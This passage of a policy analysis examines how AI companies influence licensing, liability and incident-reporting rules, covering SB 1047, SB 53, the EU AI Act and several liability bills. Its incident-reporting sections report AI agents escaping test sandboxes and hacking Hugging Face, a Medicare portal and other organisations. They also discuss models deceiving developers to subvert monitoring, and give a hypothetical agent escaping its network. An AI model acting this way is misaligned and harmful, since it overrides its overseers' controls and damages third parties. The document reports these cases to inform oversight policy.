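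These events complicate the claim that licensing protects incumbents, because the government held back two of the most established developers in the world. But OpenAI waited only 12 days for its broad launch, and its chief executive had direct access to the people deciding. A company with no contacts in the White House would have struggled even to learn what the test was. Firms cannot lobby to change the wording of an unwritten standard, but they can lobby on behalf of their own models, and the public has no text to compare the result with. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished in October.

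The choice of trusted partners also affects competition among AI companies' customers. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the selection criteria are still undefined and that early access could be a considerable advantage. A bank that gets a model a month before its rivals has reason to maintain good relations with both the developer and the officials.

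### What OpenAI and Anthropic now want

OpenAI's position has changed several times since Altman's testimony.

| Date | Company | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | A licensing agency and independent audits |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary testing in exchange for protection from state AI laws |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory federal evaluation that cannot block a release |
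| June 2026 | Anthropic | Compulsory testing, with government power to block or reverse a deployment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory national standards and independent assessment for a few leading laboratories |

The two proposals of June 2026 differ on whether the government should have a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that under OpenAI's plan the federal evaluator, CAISI, could not stop a deployment, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit how much the evaluation mattered. A company that disliked the evaluation could lobby against CAISI's budget, which would draw much less attention than lobbying against the law.

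Deadlines can also help newcomers. Cedar would save $24 million if a six-month review had to end after three months. A lawmaker who wanted to protect newcomers without letting companies escape review by stalling could give the agency a deadline and enough money to meet it, but still require companies to wait for permission if the agency was late.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, wrote in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to support some bills it had previously declined to endorse. Lehane argued that federal rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not entrench incumbents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She also reports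 that OpenAI asked for compulsory evaluation gates before deployment, but Lehane's post describes such a gate only as the company's internal practice.

Six days after the post, OpenAI backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires outside assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this was the first time the company had supported such a federal mandate. The position is stricter than OpenAI's in March 2025 but milder than a licence. Lehane's explanation may be sincere, but OpenAI had also just been vetted under rules it could not read, and a published statute without a veto would be better for almost any developer.

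Anthropic's position is harder to explain as self-protection, because the company had more to lose from a government veto. It learned this two days after proposing one. Still, a well-staffed incumbent could expect to pass the tests more easily than its challengers. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction to a bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October put the company on the defensive. Such a draft is useful evidence whatever its merits, because anyone can later compare it with what Congress passes.

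Advocacy groups outside the industry, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked the Senate that September to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. They wanted mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, but did not ask for a licence by name.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's nearest equivalent to a licence applies to high-risk AI systems, not to frontier models as such. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that EU safety law already regulates, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces this procedure to EU product-safety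 law.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, large technology companies lobbied during the initial drafting for providers to assess high-risk systems themselves. The adopted Act mostly allows this. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight listed high-risk areas assess their own systems without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, providers may do the same only if they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require outside approval.

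The outcome matches what the companies requested, but the Commission's first published proposal, in 2021, already divided assessment between companies and outside certifiers in much the same way. There is no earlier draft to show what the companies changed. EU law had also let manufacturers assess many of their own ordinary products long before anyone lobbied about AI. The Act's recitals also state that outside assessment should be limited at first because professional certifiers had too little experience with these risks.

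Self-assessment does little to keep out competitors, because small providers also avoid the assessor's fee. If the companies captured this part of the Act, the capture was corrosive, meaning that it weakened the rules, and its effects depend on how demanding the technical standards are. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that providers' discretion and industry's role in writing those standards could dilute the Act's constraints on AI agents. The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

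### Who controls a licence

*Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator write the requirements for a licence, but the regulator will depend on developers to explain what is technically possible. The NSA's classified threshold is much harder for a company to influence through public lobbying, but outsiders cannot check it, so they would not know if a company had influenced it privately.

Applicants produce most of the evidence under an approval scheme, and officials verify it. Under the EU's internal procedure, officials do not check the evidence before sale. The American order gives the government its own tests for hacking, but not for biological weapons or other dangers.

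Licensing laws often exempt products already on the market. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems sold before the duties begin, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. A company with many existing products can keep selling them while a newcomer's first product goes through the procedure, and this advantage grows with every month the start date is delayed.

The FRONTIER Act is unusually lopsided in that its coverage would be easier to narrow than to widen. The new Commerce official could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Companies could therefore lobby the agency for exemptions, while anyone seeking wider coverage would have to go back to Congress. In the EU, the Commission can tighten the rules by itself, through a delegated act that requires outside assessment in the seven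 areas where providers now assess themselves.

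## Is liability harder to lobby than regulation?

Under a licensing law, officials decide before release whether a model is safe enough. Under liability, a court acts only after an injury, and it awards the injured person damages if the claim meets one of three main legal tests.

- In negligence, the claimant must show that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm.
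- Under strict liability, a company that causes harm pays for it however careful it was. American courts apply this test to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.
- In product liability, the claimant must show that a defect caused the harm. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning.

Product liability is strict in name, but American courts often judge a design by whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

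In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a $4 million safeguard would remove a 0.1% chance of a model causing $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is $20 million, so a company that skips the safeguard is negligent.

### Doing nothing leaves companies liable

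A company that opposes a licensing bill wins if the legislature does nothing, but inaction leaves it exposed to liability. Every American state already has tort law, which compensates people for injuries and covers AI developers unless somebody changes it. A company that wants protection has to get a bill passed, and a bill that takes away people's right to sue tends to attract attention.

A claimant also has reasons to persist that an official lacks. She has lost something, and her lawyer may be working for a share of the damages. A company that might win over the head of an agency can't win over everyone its product might injure. Its lobbyists also can't meet the judge in private, because court rules forbid either side to discuss a pending case with the judge without the other.

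Large firms have the most to fear from liability because lawyers prefer to sue defendants who can pay. All of this helps explain why Dickinson would leave AI mostly to general law. But even if companies can't lobby the judge, they can influence what happens in and around a lawsuit.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She applied existing state law, so the claims could proceed without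 an AI statute.

The ruling never reached an appeal court. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement can be the best outcome for a grieving family, but it leaves the next claimant without a verdict or a binding precedent. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that defendants who expect many similar lawsuits can settle the cases they are likely to lose and fight the rest, so that published decisions gradually favour them. An incumbent AI firm can expect many similar lawsuits, whereas most families sue once.

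The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI answered in November that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that month.

Both companies changed their products without waiting for a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls shortly after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators and journalists were also pressing them, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the changes.

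The Raines had unusually good evidence because their son's conversations were on his phone. Most evidence of whether a company was careful, such as test results and internal warnings, is on the company's own computers. A claimant has to ask the court to order disclosure, and can only ask for records that exist.

Contracts can also keep liability claims out of court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration unless the user opts out, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to move her family's case to arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. The company disputed her account.

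Legislatures can also strengthen liability claims. According to EPIC, a privacy group, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### What changed in SB 1047

The letters about California's SB 1047 and the successive versions of the bill are public. The version of 3 July 2024 (California Legislature, *CA SB1047*) would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a developer for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if nobody was harmed.

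On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It wanted them to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, but could decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The committee approved an amended bill on 15 August, and the final text is the California Legislature's *SB 1047*.

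| Term | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties for developers | For any violation | Before harm, only for missing, ignored or misdescribed protocols, or imminent catastrophic risk | Mainly for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Reasonable care, judged partly by the protocol's quality | Reasonable care, with that quality among four factors |
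| Deletion of a dangerous model | A court could order it | Replace with secure storage | Not mentioned |
| Penalty of perjury | Applied to developers' certifications | Remove | Removed |
| New state agency for frontier models | Created | Abolish | Abolished, with some powers moved elsewhere |
| Contents of the protocol | Set by statute | Leave to the company | Set by statute |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |

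The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, acknowledged Anthropic's influence, saying he believed he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the organisations sponsoring the bill, attributed the new limit on penalties to concerns about premature enforcement (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). But Anthropic was not the only critic. WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* describes the amendments as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google.

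One of the four factors in the final text is whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers. That phrase does not appear in Anthropic's letter. It was already in the bill that June, in a passage on jury instructions that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its analysis. Anthropic may have persuaded legislators to move the idea into the main liability section, but the drafters had thought of it first.

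Legislators narrowed the penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Its proposal would have let the state act before any harm against a company that published no protocol or lied about following one. The final bill would generally have imposed no civil penalty on such a company unless the violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

The bill's provision on court orders changed in the other direction. The July version let a court order a shutdown only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition and allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief". On 21 August Anthropic (2024) complained to Governor Newsom that the attorney general could still use such orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. According to Calvin's overview, however, California courts grant such orders only when there is a threat of irreparable injury. Anthropic described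 the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, had argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The final bill still covered developers whose models "materially enabled" a catastrophe, so that request largely failed. A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still urged a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition.

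This is unusually strong evidence of influence, but it is less clear whether the public was worse off as a result. Anthropic argued that officials might enforce the wrong precautions because nobody yet knew which ones worked. That argument is serious when applied to most of the protocol's contents but weak when applied to whether the company published a protocol at all, and Anthropic did not use it against the publication requirement.

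The new standard also gives incumbents some influence over future cases. If a court compares a developer's protocol with those of its peers, the leading companies' practices become the benchmark. Anthropic's July letter describes protocols as documenting what companies believe to be "a reasonable standard of care". But the bill called the four factors "relevant but not conclusive", which would have let a court find that the whole industry was careless. Hand did this in 1932, when he held a tugboat owner liable for lacking a working radio although few owners supplied one.

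SB 1047 also lacked one of liability's main protections against lobbying, because only the attorney general could have sued under it. An injured person would have had to rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill left in place. But the bill would have helped her prove a case by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to ensure that harm could be traced to the model that caused it. It would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted that liability to users.

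### "No liability" in SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener proposed SB 53, which added no liability for harm. He ended a message announcing the bill's July 2025 amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. According to his press release on the California State Senate website, the bill imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. Ordinary tort law still applies to those harms.

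No draft of SB 53 contained such a provision, so comparing drafts cannot show who kept it out. Wiener had just seen a bill with liability terms fail after a long industry campaign. He may have decided that a second attempt would fail too, in which case the companies got what they wanted without campaigning again. He was also following a report by experts Newsom had appointed, which concentrated on transparency.

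The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They include cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding an exception for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

Alder, the invented incumbent with a $375 million training run, would have faced a maximum penalty under SB 1047 of $37.5 million (10% of the training cost) for a first violation and $112.5 million for a later one. Under SB 53, its maximum is $1 million per violation. Birch, the laboratory with a $150 million training run and $20 million in revenue, would have faced up to $15 million for a first violation under SB 1047. It faces no penalty under SB 53, whose penalties cover only large developers.

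Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, citing lessons from the earlier bill. In its August 2024 letter, it had listed three essential elements of a good law, including transparency and a "harder" incentive to make safety plans effective, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. SB 53 provides transparency but little of the harder incentive, since it penalizes a company for ignoring its own framework but not for writing a poor one. Anthropic may have changed its mind or preferred a weak law to none.

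### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed two liability laws on the same day in September 2022. One survived.

| | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Fault | Defect |
| Who could claim | People and companies | People only |
| Harms covered | Those that national law already recognised, including discrimination | Death, injury, property damage and loss of data |
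| Help with evidence | Disclosure for high-risk systems, and a presumption that the fault caused the system's output | Disclosure, and presumptions of defect and causation in difficult cases |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in 2025 | Adopted in 2024, with national laws due by 9 December 2026 |

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed industry lobbying. Technology associations had argued that the revised product law made a second directive unnecessary. But several national governments whose support the proposal needed were also unenthusiastic. The announcement came on the day that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned European leaders in Paris against excessive AI regulation, though the Commission had surely planned the withdrawal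 earlier.

The revised Product Liability Directive is stricter than would be likely if industry always got its way. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which software associations had opposed. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The directive also stops member states from capping a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products, which the 1985 law allowed.

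The two proposals had the same author and faced many of the same lobbyists, but one of them revised an existing law. Blocking that one would have left companies under the old directive, while blocking the other left them with no new rules. The withdrawal most hurts people whom a biased system wrongly turns down for a job, because the product directive doesn't cover that kind of harm.

### Immunity in exchange for documents

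Some bills would use safety documents to protect developers from lawsuits. Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms", the bill's term for catastrophes, if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

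Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so SB 3444 would protect a developer that was merely careless. In the earlier example, a company that skipped the $4 million safeguard faced an expected $20 million in damages. Under the bill, it would face none if it had published its reports and had not realised how serious the risk was, so it would have a reason not to investigate the risk too closely.

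The shield would also cover only the largest harms, so a careless developer would owe compensation for an accident just short of the bill's definition of a critical harm but nothing for a worse one.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible". He objected that developers would get almost total protection in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses have the technology. Fear of unlimited damages could keep a useful model off the market, but that is a better argument for a cap or compulsory insurance than for leaving victims with nothing.

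SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, was still in committee in April, and the frontier law that Illinois enacted in July was a different bill, SB 315. OpenAI's support therefore shows what the company wanted, but so far Illinois has not enacted it.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offers developers a similar bargain with narrower immunity. Developers that had published certain technical documents about a model would be immune when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The client could still sue the professional.

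How much a liability law exposes developers depends heavily on how it treats their safety documents in court. A poor safety protocol would have counted against the developer under SB 1047, but under SB 3444 it would protect the developer as well as a good one would, as long as it met the publication requirement.

### How nuclear power got its cap

The American nuclear industry won a limit on its liability before it had built much. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Industry representatives told Congress they would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power* (1978).

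The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what victims of a single nuclear accident could recover at $560 million, made up of $60 million in private insurance and up to $500 million from the government. A government study published that year estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so the cap might have covered as little as 8% of it.

Congress gave the industry close to what it had publicly requested. But Congress also wanted private nuclear power for its own reasons, and the act gave victims a guaranteed fund in return. From 1966, Congress had operators give up most of their legal defences in a serious accident, so victims no longer had to prove negligence. Whether the act was capture depends on whether the country would have been better off without the reactors.

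The act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, until the end of 2065. The cap stayed at $560 million throughout the 1970s, while consumer prices more than doubled. Later amendments moved most of the cost from the government to the industry. Each operator now insures its own site and must contribute if another company's reactor has an accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

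AI companies would find it harder to threaten to leave, because they have already released their models without a liability cap. If they do ask for one, the nuclear example suggests that a legislature could demand two things in exchange, neither of which SB 3444 required: a fund that pays victims without a long trial, and contributions from every developer, so that each has a reason to watch the others.

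### Harms that damages cannot reach

The nuclear industry's argument points to the main weakness of liability, which is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical start-up, has $200 million in assets and faces the same 0.1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage. It can lose only $200 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it has no financial reason to buy the $4 million safeguard. Alder has $100 billion in assets, so its expected loss is the full $20 million and it buys the safeguard.

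Liability therefore burdens the incumbent more than its small competitor, which is unusual among regulatory triggers. Legislators could correct this by requiring every developer to carry insurance, but the premiums would become a barrier to entry. Alder could not pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe either.

Causation is often just as hard to prove. If someone releases a virus after asking three chatbots for advice and reading a dozen scientific papers, a court may never learn which source made the difference. If victims have only a one-in-ten chance of proving their case, Alder's expected loss falls from $20 million to $2 million, and it too skips the safeguard. Keeping evidence out of court can therefore save a company as much as a low liability cap.

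Liability can affect a company's behaviour before any harm occurs, but only if the company believes it will have to pay. A developer racing to release a model may care more about next month's sales than about a judgment in six years. Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. Companies would then pay for some of that risk while they still can, but only after a smaller accident has happened.

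None of these limits results from lobbying, but they mean that a company might prefer liability to regulation for the worst risks, because it would pay nothing unless a disaster happened and only part of the cost if one did. Critics could suspect Anthropic of this motive in its 2024 proposal, although the company also asked for a wider duty to prevent misuse than some other businesses would accept.

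### Who controls liability

Judges wrote most of the tests for liability long before AI companies existed, and no developer can change what counts as a death or a destroyed building. The standard of "reasonable care" is easier to influence. Courts look at what similar companies do, so the leading developers can change the standard through their own practice, without lobbying.

The defendant often holds the documents that the claimant needs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive reduces this advantage by requiring courts to presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep detailed test records, so that there was evidence to disclose.

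Tort law by default exempts no AI developer, large or small. Companies get exemptions through statutes such as SB 3444, or through arbitration clauses, which any company can put in its terms of service without a legislative vote. A developer with few assets is also partly exempt in practice, because it can't pay damages beyond what it has.

Courts change liability rules slowly, one case at a time, and a company can delay a change by settling. Legislatures can change the rules faster. A company that fails to get immunity in one state can try another, but it would need to succeed in many states or persuade Congress to override state law.

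## Who decides what counts as a reportable incident?

A liability case needs an injured person who is willing to sue. An incident-reporting law is triggered by an event, which the company must report to the government even if nobody complains. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had such laws for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

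Before an incident is reported, someone has to notice the event, which often happens on the developer's own servers, and someone has to decide whether it fits the legal definition. The developer controls these steps unless an outsider discovers the event first. If the event fits the definition, a reporting deadline starts, a regulator receives a report, and the public may or may not hear about it.

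Several incidents in 2026 show how much can go wrong before a regulator hears anything. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, during an internal hacking evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company (Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI had seen models getting out of their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation run, as it admitted in a report described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin (2026)). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin (2026)) reports several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

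In other cases the company knew but was slow to tell anyone. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to inform the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports both cases and adds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

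### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | What a developer must report | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police |
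| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state's new AI office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |

California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two states' reporting duties begin in 2027.

The EU defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague and that industry has complained about them. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on the definition in September 2025, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes incidents involving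 general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report most other harms. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch the press and incident databases for cases they have missed and give outsiders a way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

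In California a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that does over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

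Only the fourth can occur without anybody suffering harm, and it carries two conditions that the developer is best placed to judge.

Reporting deadlines under these laws depend heavily on when the clock starts. Suppose an engineer notices something odd on day 3 and the company's lawyers conclude on day 40 that it meets the definition. If California's 15 days run from the engineer's discovery, the report is due on day 18. But the developer could argue that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decided that it was one, which would move the deadline to day 55. Governor Hochul's announcement of the RAISE Act described New York's 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, which would put the deadline on day 43. The Code leaves less room for delay because its clock starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement,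 and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

The public learns little under any of these rules. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. From January 2027, the emergency-services office will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. EU officials must also keep business secrets confidential, and neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish a report.

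### An agent that gets out and does no damage

Alder, the invented incumbent, is testing an unreleased model on hacking exercises inside a closed network. The model finds a badly configured server, reaches the internet through it, reads public documentation on another company's website and returns to finish its exercise. An engineer finds the traffic in the logs three days later, and nobody has lost anything.

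| Definition | Must Alder report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | None of the listed harms occurred |
| Code of Practice | No | The agent breached nobody's security except Alder's own, and not seriously |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Almost certainly not | Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Probably, within 72 hours | The model acted on its own and Alder's controls failed |
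| SB 1047, final text | Probably, within 72 hours | The same |

The last two definitions did not require harm. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered several kinds of event if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. SB 1047 used nearly the same wording. Alder could argue that reading a public website does not demonstrate an increased risk, but it would know that a prosecutor might disagree.

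Neither definition is law, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York switched to California's text. New York kept its faster deadline for developers to report incidents, but the deadline applies to a much shorter list of events.

If the agent had guessed a password on the other company's server and copied some files, the Code might have required a report within five days, depending on whether the breach was serious. The three state laws still would not have required one unless the agent had also deceived Alder in the way California's law describes.

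### How harm became a condition

California's definition was once broader, and the official record explicitly describes the narrowing as a concession to the bill's opponents. Besides the lower penalties, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists a reduction of "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". The final text applies the harm condition to stolen weights and loss of control, so those are presumably the categories that were narrowed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology association opposed it unless amended.

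The legislature's own staff said that industry opposition shaped the trigger, which is good evidence that it did. Their statement doesn't show which association asked for the harm condition, or whether any association did so in writing. Companies were also divided over the bill, which Anthropic supported.

The drawback of the change became apparent within a year. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a British-American research institute. Senator Wiener called the gap a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three states.

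OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have changed its mind. It also had less to lose by making the request then than before the hack, when no regulator was asking it about escaped agents.

### Microsoft and the near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the invented escape at Alder. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an April 2025 paper that appears to be Microsoft's, asked the drafters to remove obligations to track, document and report near misses. It proposed limiting the duty to "confirmed serious incidents" and making anything further voluntary. The paper argued that the scope of "near miss" was unclear, that the Act covered only confirmed incidents, and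 that companies should focus their limited resources, including incident-response teams, on the worst cases.

The legal argument for excluding near misses is fairly good, since Article 55 of the Act requires reports of serious incidents, and something that led to no harm isn't one. But the word "confirmed" comes from Microsoft, not the Act's definition, and adding it would have let a company postpone a report until it had finished investigating. OpenAI later apologised for doing this in Australia, where it had withheld its preliminary findings until its internal investigation was complete.

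The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has no separate duty to report near misses. A company reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns from its monitoring, which may involve data on near misses. An escape that never leads to a serious incident therefore doesn't have to be reported. Microsoft got most of what it wanted on near misses but didn't get the "confirmed" standard, because the Code's reporting deadline runs from a reasonable suspicion. The text doesn't show whether Microsoft or the wording of Article 55 persuaded the drafters.

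The argument about resources is weaker, because near misses provide most of the information. Suppose that across the industry, agents escape without doing damage 60 times a year and cause serious harm twice a year, and then both rates double. A regulator that sees only the serious cases would see about four instead of two, but it would see four or more by chance in about one year in seven even if nothing had changed. If it also saw near misses rise from 60 to 120, it could be quite sure that something was wrong.

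The invented numbers hold only if companies report honestly, which they have little reason to do if each report invites an investigation. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. GovAI recommends trying a similar safe harbour for AI, alongside mandatory reporting of near misses. Developers' lobbyists would presumably want to help draft the safe harbour, and a broad one could give developers immunity in exchange for paperwork, as SB 3444 offered to do.

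### The Commission and the research exemption

The EU's rules had their first test in 2026. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August, and OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg has since reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent the requests and was still assessing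 the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Even the best-documented incident, the Hugging Face attack, does not clearly meet the Act's definition. Herbosch argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously harmed. They note that the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. A company that did not want to report the attack could therefore have found a credible legal argument for staying silent.

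OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in other cases. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly found flaw. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless and could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

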